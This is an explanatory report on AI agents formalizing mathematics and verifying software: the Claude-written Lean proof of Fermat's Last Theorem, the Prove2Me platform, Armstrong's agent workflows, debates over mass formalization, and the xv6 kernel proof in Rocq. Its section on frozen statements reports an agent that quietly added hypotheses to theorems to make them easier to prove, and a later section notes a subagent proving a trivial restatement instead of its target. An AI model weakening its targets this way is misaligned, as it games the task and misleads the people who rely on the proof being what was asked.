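But files preserve mistakes as well as progress. Early in that project, the agents assumed a condition that most of the relevant objects don't satisfy, then built many lemmas on it. Lean accepted the proofs, and people discovered the problem only when they read the blueprint. They reviewed it six times and found 10 to 30 issues each time. The failed version of LeanMarathon also had a permanent record, which grew steadily less faithful to the paper. A repository can keep a project going for days, but it needs rules that require repeated checks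 of its contents against the source.

People wrote those rules, often after watching a run fail. LeanMarathon's Erdős–Graham run took three days without intervention, but that doesn't include the failed twelve-day run from which its designers learned what to change.

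## Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote it in the margin of a book around 1637. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, spent a year repairing a gap a reviewer had found, and published the first correct version in 1995. Anthropic's post *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (4 September 2026) presents a complete proof in Lean that dozens of Claude agents wrote between 7 and 17 August. The Lean proof is about 13 million lines long, roughly 65 times the length of the combined sphere-packing code and more than five times the length of Mathlib.

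A companion document, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, gives a timeline of the run with excerpts from the agents' reasoning. Claude chose most of the excerpts, and Anthropic did not verify the mathematics in them. They illustrate well how the agents worked, but they are not a fair sample.

### The argument that Claude formalized

The proof follows a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor, the former student who had helped Wiles close the gap. The proof only needs to cover n = 4 and the odd primes, because every larger exponent is a multiple of one of these. A solution for n = 15, for example, is also a solution for n = 3, since a¹⁵ = (a⁵)³. Fermat proved the case n = 4. Claude's main argument works only for primes from 17 upwards, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a blog post by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London,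 who has led a human project to formalize the theorem since 2024. The smaller odd primes are covered by an earlier Lean project, which proved the theorem for the odd "regular" primes, including every odd prime below 37.

Suppose, then, that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for such a prime p. These numbers define an elliptic curve called the Frey curve:

y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ).

For almost any prime ℓ, we can count the solutions of this equation when we treat numbers that differ by a multiple of ℓ as equal. The curve is modular if the coefficients of a single modular form match all these counts. (Modular forms are the symmetric functions behind Viazovska's magic function.) The proof then has three main parts:

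- Mazur's theorem shows that a certain system of symmetries, which depends on the curve and on p, does not break up into simpler pieces.
- The method of Wiles and Taylor shows that the Frey curve is modular. It starts from the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, which supplies a modular form that matches the counts modulo 3. A step called modularity lifting turns this into an exact match. If the prime 3 is unsuitable, the proof switches to 5.
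- Ribet's theorem uses both results to produce a modular form of a very restricted kind, a nonzero cusp form of weight 2 and level 2. No such form exists, so the solution that we started from can't exist either.

Each of these theorems depends on a large body of earlier work, much of which Mathlib lacked. Claude had to build modular curves, their Jacobians, Hecke algebras and many other objects before it could state some of the main steps.

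### Why the first attempts failed

Anthropic says that several earlier attempts began well, but that the agents soon lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University lab that helped solve the problem, adds that the agents also duplicated each other's work. Code from these attempts makes up about 7% of the final proof, excluding generated boilerplate. That is over 700,000 lines, about a third of the size of Mathlib, so the eleven days don't include all the work behind the result.

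The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform for collaborative formalization built by a group around Tianyi Peng, who works at both Columbia and Anthropic. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prove2Me* that many agents can't simply fill in the `sorry`s in a shared set of files, because their edits interfere with one another and Lean has to recompile every file that depends on a changed one. Meta's textbook agents had this problem when they queued to merge their changes.

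The unit of work on Prove2Me is a card, which contains one theorem statement in Lean, ending in `sorry`, with the imports it needs and a description in ordinary language. Nobody can edit a card once it is posted. The proof goes in a separate file, and the platform accepts it only if Lean compiles it and it proves exactly the statement on the card. An agent can also submit a disproof.

A proof may use other cards, even unproved ones. Chen and colleagues give the example of a theorem that if more than half the corners of an n-dimensional cube are marked, then some marked corner has at least √n marked neighbours. (On a square, any three corners include one that is next to both of the others.) One agent's proof derived this theorem from four lemmas, mostly about matrices. Once Lean had accepted the derivation, each lemma became a separate task that an agent could work on without downloading the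 main theorem. When the last lemma was proved, the platform automatically marked the theorem as proved.

Anthropic credits the platform with three improvements. The links between cards form a shared dependency graph, so any agent can see what is still open and choose its next task without having to remember what earlier agents did. Keeping statements separate from proofs reduces compilation, because a proof depends only on the statements of the cards it uses, and agents can change one card's proof without recompiling the cards that depend on it. Agents can also search the descriptions for existing results instead of proving them again.

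It is uncertain how much of the success is due to Prove2Me. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* describes the platform as the only thing that changed between failure and success. Anthropic's account doesn't support this, since the run also had code left over from the failed attempts and a new multi-agent harness based on Claude Code. Prove2Me's makers are also among those who credit it. In their own paper, Chen and colleagues are more cautious about the platform's other projects, saying they can't separate the platform's effect from that of better models.

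### The run

Anthropic started the run in the early hours of 7 August. It used a general-purpose internal research model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, rather than a specialized prover.

| Time | Progress on the platform |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Existence of the special primes that modularity lifting needs |
| 8 August | About 2,100 theorems; the switch from 3 to 5 |
| 11 August | The required case of Mazur's theorem |
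| 12 August | More than 10,000 theorems |
| 14 August | The central step of Ribet's theorem |
| 17 August, 11:05 am | The required case of the Langlands–Tunnell theorem |
| 17 August, 10:00 pm | Modularity lifting, Ribet's theorem and Fermat's Last Theorem |

The last three results were completed together because they all depended on one card that was still unproved. Within seconds of an agent proving that card, the platform marked everything above it as proved.

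The final proof uses 29,511 theorem cards, and the agents wrote about six billion output tokens. The average of about 200,000 tokens per theorem is roughly three times the limit for one run of Seed-Prover 1.5, but it includes planning, reviews and failed attempts, so the successful proofs took fewer. Each theorem was a separate task that Lean checked separately, and the agents completed nearly two of these tasks per minute over the whole run. Without boilerplate, the average proof had about 360 lines and 18 helper lemmas of its own.

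The agents were poor at predicting how long the work would take. On the morning of 11 August, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem. By mid-afternoon, they had lowered the estimate to between a few days and a week. They finished at 9:40 that evening. On 16 August, one agent received a step in the Langlands–Tunnell part that the agents had expected to take weeks. The agent finished it in two hours and sixteen minutes, with a 7,300-line proof that the platform accepted on the first try. It attributed this mostly to a proof it had written the previous Friday, which already contained the hard part in another form.

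Other estimates were too short. One agent had rated a lemma at a few days of work, but another noticed that, as stated, it required Ribet's theorem, which was estimated at months in the plan. The second agent also saw that the lemma was easy for the Frey curve, the only case the main proof needed. The agents finished Ribet's theorem itself a week later. They may have based their estimates on how long such work takes people, which would explain why the estimates were so often too long. But Claude chose most of the excerpts, and it may have favoured the most striking cases.

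### Agents checking each other's statements

Before an agent tried to prove a card, other agents usually checked that its statement was true. Without this review, agents could spend days trying to prove a false lemma while others built on it.

On the last morning, an agent approved a lemma after checking it partly by general argument. Another agent calculated one of the cases instead and found a counterexample before anyone had written a proof that relied on the lemma.

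The other example came from that evening, an hour and a half before the end. It involved maps between abelian varieties, which are higher-dimensional relatives of elliptic curves whose points can be added together. The lemma assumed in effect that two maps are equal if they agree after we multiply their outputs by a number r. Angles give a simpler illustration of why this is false. Doubling 10° gives 20°, and doubling 190° gives 380°, which is the same direction as 20°. So a map that leaves every angle unchanged and a map that adds 180° are different, but doubling their outputs gives the same result.

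The assumption would have been correct if the Lean statement had required both maps to respect addition, since this rules out adding a fixed amount. A Claude agent had already approved the lemma. After another agent objected, the first agent reconsidered, found its mistake and decided to post a correction. Less than three hours earlier, an agent had made much the same mistake in its own work and noticed it without help.

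The agents could repair errors quickly. At 10:10 am on 15 August, they discovered that a statement was false. They corrected it, and by 12:54 pm they had proved the whole branch that depended on it. The agents' labels suggest that the branch's main statement was by then in its sixth version. Nobody can edit a card, so each correction requires a new card and new proofs for whatever used the old one. Meta's textbook agents, by contrast, had kept building on a faulty definition.

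In both cases from 17 August, the first reviewer had approved a false statement, so a single review by the same model was not reliable. Anthropic does not report how many false statements the reviews caught or missed. A missed one could waste effort but could not make the final theorem wrong.

### What people contributed

According to Anthropic, people wrote no mathematics during the run and no Lean except the statement of the final theorem. Written slightly more compactly, it is:

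```lean
theorem fermat_last_theorem (a b c n : ℕ) (hn : 3 ≤ n) :
    0 < a → 0 < b → 0 < c → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

People also encouraged the agents and occasionally commented on priorities. For example, Peng told them that "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority" and asked them to finish Mazur's theorem soon. The first message takes expertise to write because it picks out a specific object that the rest of the proof needs. A human reviewer also commented on which of Mazur's arguments the agents had followed, but only after they had finished that part.

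Humans contributed much more before the run. The agents had a detailed published exposition to follow, and mathematicians had studied the proof for thirty years. The opening steps follow the blueprint of Buzzard's project, and Claude adapted 106 files from that project and the one on regular primes. Those files are a tiny share of the 60,474 in the release, but some of them concern modularity lifting, one of the hardest parts of the proof.

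The agents did the rest of the planning. They chose the definitions, stated the intermediate theorems and decided which special cases were enough. Gauss had similar freedom when it formalized sphere packing in 24 dimensions, but that proof was about a hundredth of the size.

### From "proved" to checked

Shortly after 10 pm on 17 August, a team member asked in a chat whether the whole theorem was formalized. One of the agents replied that the accurate description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

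Prove2Me compiles each proof separately. When a proof uses other cards, Lean assumes their statements are true without checking their proofs. The platform then uses its records to determine whether those cards have been proved too. If the records were wrong, two cards might rely on each other, which would leave both unproved, or a proof might have compiled against a statement slightly different from the one on its card. The platform is designed to prevent such errors, but Lean's kernel doesn't check the software that tracks the cards.

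The team closed this gap in several steps:

1. On 18 August, it recompiled all 29,511 cards from source outside the platform. The plan was to confirm that every proof matched its card, that it used no axioms beyond Lean's standard three and the cards it declared, and that no chain of cards led back to itself.
2. The next day, it built everything as one Lean project. The build fails if a `sorry` remains or if the final theorem depends on any axiom besides the standard three. It also derives Mathlib's own version of Fermat's Last Theorem. Claude had expected the preparation for this step to take about a week.
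3. Comparator accepted the released files, using a reference statement that imports only Mathlib.
4. Nanoda, the separately written checker, accepted every declaration. Anthropic had modified it slightly to make it faster, without changing its rules.

The list of axioms is an important part of these checks. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used a Lean bug outside the kernel to produce a short fake proof that the editor marked as correct. Only an extra axiom in the list revealed that it was fake.

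Buzzard compiled the code himself and ran comparator on it. An agent could in principle exploit a bug in Lean, so he had an AI agent pick out every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, The Next Web reports. There were about 100 such lines, and they turned out to define a convenient tactic. Buzzard considers it extremely unlikely that the proof depends on a trick, because the code visibly develops the mathematics that the argument needs.

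These checks establish the final theorem, whose statement involves only whole numbers and powers. A reader therefore doesn't have to trust any of the thousands of definitions that Claude wrote. A bad definition of a modular curve could have stopped the proof from working, but it couldn't have changed the meaning of the result. This is a big advantage over formalizing a textbook, where someone has to check every definition because each is part of the result.

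### The state of the code

About two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude to compare the proof with Buzzard's project and explain what would keep the proof out of Mathlib. Claude answered with a long list of defects.

About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat, word for word, a statement in another proof file. Around a fifth of the lines in these files duplicate declarations found elsewhere, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Searching the descriptions evidently did not prevent this, probably because the search covers only the cards and not the 533,000 helper lemmas inside the proofs. Agents also had little reason to share these lemmas, because their work was kept separate so that it could run in parallel.

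Claude proved the results of Mazur, Ribet, Wiles, and Langlands and Tunnell only in the cases that Fermat's Last Theorem requires. The project's documentation includes a warning against citing them as formalizations of the general theorems. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) used AI agents to compare selected parts of the code with the original papers and found further differences. For example, Darmon, Diamond and Taylor define a modular curve geometrically, while Claude's definition requires only that the coefficients of a modular form match the counts of solutions. The two definitions are equivalent, but Asher found no proof of this in the code, so anyone who needs the geometric version would have to add that proof. None of the differences turned out to be a mathematical error.

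**Compilation.** Compiling everything from scratch takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on a machine with 96 processor cores and 512 GiB of memory. Buzzard found that this is nearly 20 times as long as Mathlib takes. About 11,700 files raise or otherwise change Lean's limits on computation, in some cases to 2,000 times the default.

Updating from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, with the matching version of Mathlib, changed 7,620 of the 29,511 main proof files, and 5,672 of those needed individual repairs. This happened even though almost a third of the code, in bytes, is generated text meant to keep each proof's surroundings stable.

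The proof is also hard to read. It has no comments, because the agents had mixed mathematical explanations with notes about their work and Anthropic removed them all before the release. Many lemmas have machine-generated names, and more than 900 files exceed Mathlib's limit of 1,500 lines, compared with only two files in Mathlib itself.

Claude suggested that people could use parts of the code as a reference when they write general versions for Mathlib. Reviewers would still have to check those versions, and they are scarce. Mathlib has about 3,000 open proposals for changes, more than 600 of them in the active review queue. According to Buzzard, its reviewers are reluctant to spend time on AI-generated code because most of it is poor. Mathlib also requires contributors to understand everything they submit, and nobody can yet claim to understand these 13 million lines.

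### Buzzard's verdict

Buzzard wrote on Xena that mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" about the mathematics from the proof. He was already 99.9% sure that Fermat's Last Theorem had been proved correctly, and most number theorists had no doubt. As far as he could tell, the formalization follows the early literature and adds nothing to it.

He was much more enthusiastic about what it shows is possible. If AI can formalize thousands of pages of literature in eleven days, he expects it will soon formalize new research as it appears, making review less painful and exposing incomplete arguments. He is especially interested in the Langlands program, his own broad area of number theory, where some papers rely on results that are "known to the experts" but may not be written down. Such papers will be a harder test than Fermat's Last Theorem, whose proof experts had already examined and explained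 in detail.

Buzzard doesn't think the result makes his project redundant. His five-year grant required him only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s, and Claude's proof goes well beyond that. But he also promised to add general definitions from modern number theory to Mathlib and to write a document that lets people explore a more modern proof, and Claude's code does neither.

His grant was worth £1 million, and he wondered whether Anthropic had spent more. The Next Web calculated that six billion output tokens would cost $300,000 at the public price of Claude Fable 5.1. This is only a rough guide. Anthropic pays less than its customers to run its own models, but the figure also leaves out input tokens, which far outnumbered output tokens in Meta's textbook project. Smaller projects on the same platform need far less. For example, Anthropic researchers formalized Vinogradov's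 three primes theorem in three days with three personal Claude subscriptions.

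## Research papers formalized on consumer subscriptions

The three primes theorem, which Ivan Vinogradov proved in 1937, states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Anthropic describes the theorem's formalization as a small experiment. The agents ran on three personal Claude Max plans, which anyone can buy, and collaborated only through Prove2Me, the platform used for the Fermat proof.

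The theorem is an application of the Hardy–Littlewood circle method, which turns a counting problem into an integral. For an odd number N, let S(α) be the sum of e^(2πipα) over all primes p up to N. Then

∫₀¹ S(α)³ e^(−2πiNα) dα

is the number of ordered ways to write N as a sum of three primes. Multiplying out the cube gives one term for each triple of primes, and the term integrates to 1 if the three add up to N and to 0 otherwise. The hard part is to show that the integral is positive. S(α) is large and predictable when α is near a fraction with a small denominator, and the proof has to bound it everywhere else.

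Other users of the platform have completed projects on ordinary Claude and ChatGPT plans. Chen and colleagues list four from June and July 2026, and price each at $200 per month for every person involved:

| Project | Lines of Lean | Agents | Days | Subscriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matrix completion (paper) | 81,000 | 9 | 16 | $600 |
| Sipser–Gács–Lautemann theorem (complexity theory) | 55,000 | 3 | 8 | $400 |
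| *Bandit Algorithms* (textbook) | 151,000 | 6 | 13 | $400 |
| *Introduction to Linear Optimization* (textbook) | 17,000 | 4 | 7 | $200 |

Meta estimated a cost of $100,000 for its combinatorics textbook, but Chen and colleagues warn against comparing that figure directly with subscription costs. Meta priced every token, while subscribers pay a flat fee that can be far below the metered price, as it was for Urban's topology project.

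### Seven projects in three weeks

*Autoformalization is now very easy* (Armstrong, 2026) lists seven projects that Scott Armstrong and his collaborators formalized in two to three weeks. Armstrong is a mathematician at the CNRS and Sorbonne University who works on partial differential equations. When he finished his first large formalization in April, he did not expect to be formalizing his own research papers by the end of the year.

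The best-known result on the list is the 1982 Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. It shows that the set of points in space and time where a solution breaks down is too small to contain a curve. The formalization took roughly 48 hours and 414,000 lines. Formalizing a 145-page paper by Armstrong and Vicol on anomalous diffusion took about 36 hours and 270,000 lines.

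Some of the papers were only weeks old. One, by Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol, concerns a solution that OpenAI constructed, in which a smooth external force makes a fluid's motion blow up. It shows that the construction cannot be strengthened to use an analytic force, a stricter condition than smoothness. The paper's formalization took one to two days and is 87,000 lines long.

### How Armstrong's agents divide the work

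Armstrong has published his "skill files", which tell agents how to organize a large Lean project. A typical project runs as follows:

1. He puts the paper, or several accounts of the theorem, in a private repository. An agent installs Lean, Mathlib and the skill files.
2. Claude Opus 5.5 acts as the orchestrator. If there are several published proofs, it has GPT-6 Astra look for the one that is easiest to formalize, and another Opus agent checks the findings. Claude Sonnet, a cheaper model, then writes the blueprint. A sufficiently detailed paper can take the blueprint's place.
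3. The orchestrator manages the construction of a dependency graph. Agents write the main theorems and key lemmas in Lean, and these statements are then frozen, so no agent can change them.
4. Up to twelve subagents write the rest. Eight run GPT-6 Luna, which is very cheap and gets about 80% of the work right. Four run Sonnet, which audits the results. Sonnet and the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol repair what Luna gets wrong, and the orchestrator can switch up to two of the Lunas to Sol for difficult passages.

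The sessions run on a server inside tmux, a program that keeps them going after Armstrong closes his laptop. One of his sample prompts starts an agent in "yolo mode", which lets it run commands without asking permission.

Trying a cheaper model first saves money because Lean rejects failed proofs, which can then go to a stronger model. Suppose Luna costs a tenth as much per lemma as the stronger model and proves 80 of 100 lemmas. Running Luna on all 100 costs as much as running the stronger model on 10, and the stronger model then has to prove the other 20. The total is 30% of the cost of using the stronger model for all 100. The cheaper model's work still needs an audit, however, because Lean can accept a valid proof of a misstated lemma.

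Freezing a theorem's statement prevents agents from making the theorem easier by changing it. In *Autoformalizing Double Rounding* (2026), from UW PLSE, a programming-languages group at the University of Washington, an agent had nearly finished a set of theorems about rounding numbers twice when its supervisor noticed that it had added hypotheses to some of them, making them easier to prove. Freezing also locks in any mistake already in the statement, so someone has to read it carefully first.

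A single $200 plan would probably not match Armstrong's pace. He recommends both a Claude and a ChatGPT plan at that price, and he has several plans himself. He also uses a server with many processors, because the subagents all compile Lean at once and one or two large projects can slow the server down.

### How much expertise is still needed

Armstrong's arrangement may already be more elaborate than most papers need. When Liehr and colleagues started formalizing their own papers in February and March, they had to design or find special workflows, skills and tool connections. By 20 November they considered these largely unnecessary. Their guide offers a basic set of prompts for any paper under 150 pages that is self-contained apart from Mathlib. They still recommend skills as an improvement, and give further advice for longer papers and better code.

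*Formalization of Landau damping in the Vlasov–Poisson equations in Lean* (2026) began as a project for learning to use agents. An early set-up with five agents turned out to be over-engineered, and a planner, a formalizer and an auditor replaced it. The agents reasoned poorly in Lean, so they wrote each proof in ordinary language first.

Being self-contained apart from Mathlib is a demanding condition because many papers cite results the library lacks. *AutoformBench* tested models on 341 tasks from 24 advanced sources. The models' success depended less on the field of mathematics than on whether they could build the missing definitions and lemmas.

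People can now run such projects in fields they hardly know. In *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, Traytel (2026) describes using Claude to formalize a mathematical finance paper in the proof assistant Isabelle. Traytel works on connecting AI agents to Isabelle but calls himself clueless about the paper's subject. He chose it partly to avoid the urge to check on the agent every hour. His prompts mostly told Claude to formalize the paper and to keep going. Claude Fable 5 worked until it reached the subscription's usage limit, and then Claude Opus 5 continued from its notes. The finished proof took three weeks of nearly continuous work and is more than 100,000 lines long.

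*How I Vibed a Proof of Conway's Conjecture* (Abramov, 2026) describes how a programmer and self-described "math noob" spent a month of his free time obtaining a Lean proof of an open conjecture that John Conway had posed 50 years earlier. The conjecture is that if ab = cd in the omnific integers, a vast extension of the whole numbers, then there are omnific integers e, f, g and h such that a = ef, b = gh, c = eg and d = fh. With ordinary whole numbers, for example, 6 × 10 = 4 × 15 works with e = 2, f = 3, g = 2 and h = 5. Lean could check the proof, but Abramov needed people who knew the field to tell him whether the formal statement looked right.

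Larger efforts also still involve expert correction. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes an agent system that formalized 20 papers on mathematical optimization. Its developers corrected the output by hand before releasing it as a 110,910-line collection.

### The argument over mass formalization

Costs are falling so fast that some people want to formalize all known mathematics. In *Formalize everything, now!*, Asher (2026) argues that autoformalization now works at scale and that people should use it to build a formal library of that mathematics. Asher endorses Jared Duker Lichtman's call for a project to do this.

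In October, Avigad and colleagues responded to such calls. They too would like almost all of mathematics formalized, with plenty of help from AI, but they object to doing it as quickly as possible. They argue that when nobody seriously doubts a theorem, a formal proof is valuable only for what people can do with it, such as generalizing the result or connecting it to other subjects. Code that nobody uses, like the discarded sphere-packing proof, doesn't have this value.

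They go further and say that a "lousy formalization of existing results is worse than no formalization at all." They warn that a bad mass formalization could waste millions of dollars, discourage good research and disrupt the norms that mathematicians rely on, and that a spectacular failure might make a later attempt impossible.

There is less evidence that machine-written proofs do lasting damage than that they have low value. The sphere-packing team went on to write a better proof, and Buzzard is continuing his Fermat project, so a machine-written proof doesn't necessarily stop people from producing a good one. But both teams had started before the machine-written proofs appeared. We don't know how many people will decide not to begin such a project because an AI has already "done" the theorem.

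One reply is that checking a result and building a library are different aims. Liehr and colleagues write for mathematicians who want to verify results they care about, and they say contributing to the Mathlib library is a different kind of work. For a one-off check, the code only has to compile and prove the intended theorem.

This reply works better for Armstrong's new papers, which few people have had time to check, than for the Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem, which experts have studied for four decades. A formal proof gives readers of the new papers a good reason to believe the results, even if nobody reads the code. Avigad and colleagues accept that correctness can matter a great deal. They say the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result played a key role because the written proof is mostly incomprehensible. They still call it a mixed blessing, partly because a focus on correctness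 may discourage people from trying to understand the result.

The other benefits of formalization depend more on how people do it. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, gives an example from the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa project. The original theorem had a bound of 2K¹², and the mathematician Liao later reduced the exponent to 11 by changing a constant in the proof from 1/9 to 1/8. The existing Lean code seems to have made this improvement easy to formalize. In the sphere-packing project, people avoided a technical part of Viazovska's proof by finding a more direct argument. Agents can make changes like Liao's if the code is flexible enough, but people gain understanding from a more direct argument only if they work it out themselves or study what the agents did.

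The two aims also depend on each other. A one-off check is much easier when a good library already contains the background, and code written for one check can help with the next. *Formalization of Landau damping in the Vlasov–Poisson equations in Lean* advises readers to have their agents take ideas from Armstrong's repositories, including efficient ways to formalize Lᵖ and Sobolev spaces, two standard families of function spaces. Code too rough for Mathlib can therefore still be useful, if only as a source of ideas.

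### Keeping the author in charge

Some tools ask for human judgment at specific points. On Prove2Me, the person who proposes a project must confirm the main theorem, its definitions and the key lemmas one by one. To help people who can't read Lean, an agent that hasn't seen the source translates each Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics, and the person compares the translation with the source. Chen and colleagues leave all other lemmas to the agents.

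*PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a tool for authors who want to check their own papers. It first divides the paper into a dependency graph. A reviewer agent then looks for ambiguous or false statements, and another agent proposes repairs. Only after this review do agents write the Lean. The tool stops and waits for the author before it does any of the following:

- choose between readings of a statement when the text doesn't settle which one the author meant
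- make a change that would substantially alter a main result
- add a result to the author's personal library of reusable Lean code
- share the paper publicly.

The agents can make smaller repairs and add technical assumptions on their own, but they mark every change in the paper, and the author can object. In a fully automatic mode, which the author can switch on, the agents follow their own recommendations and the author reviews them afterwards. The tool's makers suggest this mode only for a first pass.

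They tested it on one of their own papers, about how treatments affect extreme outcomes, and found that five of its seven results were false as printed. The central formula in effect assumed that treated and untreated people would respond alike to the treatment at any given level of random noise. The reviewer agent built a counterexample. Half the people receive the treatment, and their outcomes grow with the noise. The other half's outcomes would have stayed close to 1 under extreme noise if they had been treated. The formula used only the treated group, so it gave 3/2, twice the true effect of 3/4.

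The authors accepted a repair that kept the formula and added the missing assumption, along with several others. Logic alone could not determine this choice, because a false theorem usually has many possible repairs, and the smallest one may drop the part the author cares about most. The finished development has about 26,000 lines and proves the revised versions of all seven results. It explicitly assumes one rate from another paper. The review also recorded 94 places where the paper was open to interpretation and the agents had settled on a particular reading.

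*Lea* (Patel, Arturi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets a mathematician step in at any time during a run. The paper cites a survey in which 81.7% of students and researchers preferred full or partial human control over formalization. In Lea's chat application, the user can edit the proof, rewrite part of the blueprint, refuse a tool call or change the strategy while the agent is working. A companion application works inside Overleaf, an online editor for mathematical papers. It labels a theorem "formalized" when its proof compiles without a `sorry`, and "verified" when the proof also passes checks of its statement and axioms. Only a person can mark it "audited", meaning that the Lean statement expresses what the author intended. The "audited" mark disappears if the theorem or any project file it depends on changes.

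In their test, a mathematician outlined a proof about partitions, the ways of writing a number as a sum of positive whole numbers. The proof sorts partitions by the largest square that fits in the corner of their diagram. For 4 + 3 + 1, drawn as rows of four, three and one dots, the square is two dots wide. The agent completed the formalization over three sessions, using 38 subagent runs and 28 human messages. Most messages confirmed a definition or an approach the agent had proposed, and the mathematician approved every new core definition. Only one subagent needed a substantial correction, after it proved a trivial restatement of an earlier lemma instead of its target.

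Patel and colleagues did not compare Lea with a more autonomous system, so the test doesn't show whether the 28 messages made the proof better. The code followed the mathematician's outline closely but needed cleanup to meet Mathlib's standards.

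## Verifying the xv6 operating system kernel

Proof assistants can also check statements about software, for example that no program can corrupt the operating system it runs on. Verifying software is closer to safety engineering than formalizing mathematics is. It also starts with less material, because most programs come without the theorem and proof that a mathematics paper supplies.

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how Kaashoek and Zeldovich used Claude Code and Rocq to prove a theorem about xv6, a small Unix-like teaching operating system that Kaashoek had helped write. An operating system's kernel is the program that controls the hardware and runs all the other programs. In this section, "kernel" always means this program, not the kernel of a proof assistant. The xv6 kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, which compile to 8,725 machine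 instructions. It runs many processes on several processor cores, can interrupt any process, and keeps a file system that survives power failures.

Earlier verified kernels had usually been designed or redesigned for verification. The verified version of seL4, the best-known example, runs on a single core and excludes devices that write to memory on their own. xv6 was not designed for verification, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed little of it apart from fixing bugs and removing some debugging features for students.

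### What the theorem covers

The main theorem specifies what can appear on the console. If the user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only `hello world` or one of a few specified errors, such as failing to start the program because memory has run out. The theorem also covers several other commands and combinations of them. For example, after `echo again > f` and a reboot, `cat f | grep a` must print `again`.

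A guarantee about console output holds only if the kernel loads the right program from disk, keeps processes out of each other's memory and recovers the file system after a crash. The kernel must do this for every possible order of events on eight cores, even if the power fails at any moment.

Some commands weaken the theorem's guarantee about console output. The user can run an unverified program in a sandbox, which stops it from opening files or killing other processes. Because the program could print a fake prompt, the theorem then allows any console output until the next reboot. If the user overwrites the shell with `echo xx > /sh`, the guarantee about output is lost permanently. In both cases, the kernel and its data still can't be corrupted.

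The proof is about the bytes of the compiled kernel, so nobody has to trust the compiler. In one place, the agents had to prove that the compiler's shortcut for division gives the right answer. The C code divides by 360 a number that is always a multiple of 360. To avoid a slow division, the compiler divided by 8 with a shift and then, instead of dividing by 45, multiplied by a constant that reverses multiplication by 45 in 64-bit arithmetic. The same trick works with 4-bit numbers, which wrap around at 16. Multiplying by 11 reverses multiplying by 3, because 3 × 11 = 33, which leaves 1 after we remove multiples of 16. To divide 12 by 3, we can calculate 12 × 11 = 132, which leaves 4.

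The theorem leaves out several things that a user would want:

- It doesn't guarantee progress. A system that printed nothing at all would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran xv6 in an emulator to confirm that it does print.
- It doesn't rule out information leaks, so one process might still learn another's secrets.
- It allows the kernel to halt when it runs out of certain resources, such as space for records of open files.
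- It applies to a mathematical model of the machine, and nobody has proved that real hardware matches the model.

### The model of the machine

The model starts from the official formal description of RISC-V, an open processor design. This description is written in a language called Sail and breaks each instruction into smaller steps, such as looking up an address and fetching the instruction from memory. Kaashoek and Zeldovich added their own models of shared memory, the disk, the serial ports, the interrupt controller and power failures.

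This level of detail matters in the memory model because two cores on a real processor can read the same address at the same moment and get different values. The model captures this with an ordered list of every write to memory, on which each core has a marker. When a core reads an address, it can pick any point from its marker onwards and gets the latest value written to that address up to that point. Instructions called fences move the marker forward, and the kernel must use them wherever an old value would cause harm.

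To test the model, they ran 77 short programs on an emulator and, where possible, on a physical RISC-V board and a simulated processor. For each result, they tried to prove that the model could produce it too. They found 35 discrepancies. In the first version of the model, for example, the disk always handled requests in order, while the emulator's disk sometimes reordered them. Correcting the model also required changing the proof about the disk driver. Such tests can't rule out further errors, and the model still has some known simplifications. The official description also had a bug, discovered when part of the proof failed, that could let one core accidentally restore a memory mapping another core had just removed.

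The statement of the xv6 theorem is much harder to check than that of Fermat's Last Theorem, which takes two lines in Lean and involves only whole numbers. The xv6 statement depends on 4,627 lines of the project's own definitions and about 21,000 lines generated from the Sail description. A mistake in any of these lines could change what the theorem means, and Rocq would still accept the proof.

### Proving one core at a time

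Eight cores and several devices can act in too many different orders for any proof to list. Concurrent separation logic, the method that Kaashoek and Zeldovich extended, avoids listing them by giving each piece of memory an owner. A proof about some code can use only what that code owns.

Suppose several cores add 1 to a shared counter protected by a lock. While the lock is free, it owns the counter. A core that acquires the lock takes ownership of the counter and must give it back when it releases the lock. In between, no other core can own the counter, so the proof can treat this core as if it were running alone. A general theorem then combines the proofs for the individual cores into one about the whole machine. To use the method, someone has to decide what owns each piece of data and when ownership changes.

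### 102 days and 6,058 prompts

The project took 102 days, including building the proof framework. The finished development has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. Tools generated a fifth of these, and agents wrote the remaining 1.27 million, or about 190 for every line of kernel source code.

The work took place in 492 agent sessions, which launched another 2,765 subagent runs. Dividing the recorded totals by the 6,058 prompts that the two researchers typed gives a rough measure of how much the agents did for each one:

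| | Total | Per human prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 501,905 | 83 |
| Active agent time | 2,153 hours | 21 minutes |
| Output tokens | 235 million | 39,000 |

The 21-minute figure includes time spent waiting for Rocq and combines the time from as many as eight sessions running at once. The software also sent 2,385 prompts of its own to keep agents going. About 9% of the sessions are missing from the records, so the true totals are somewhat higher.

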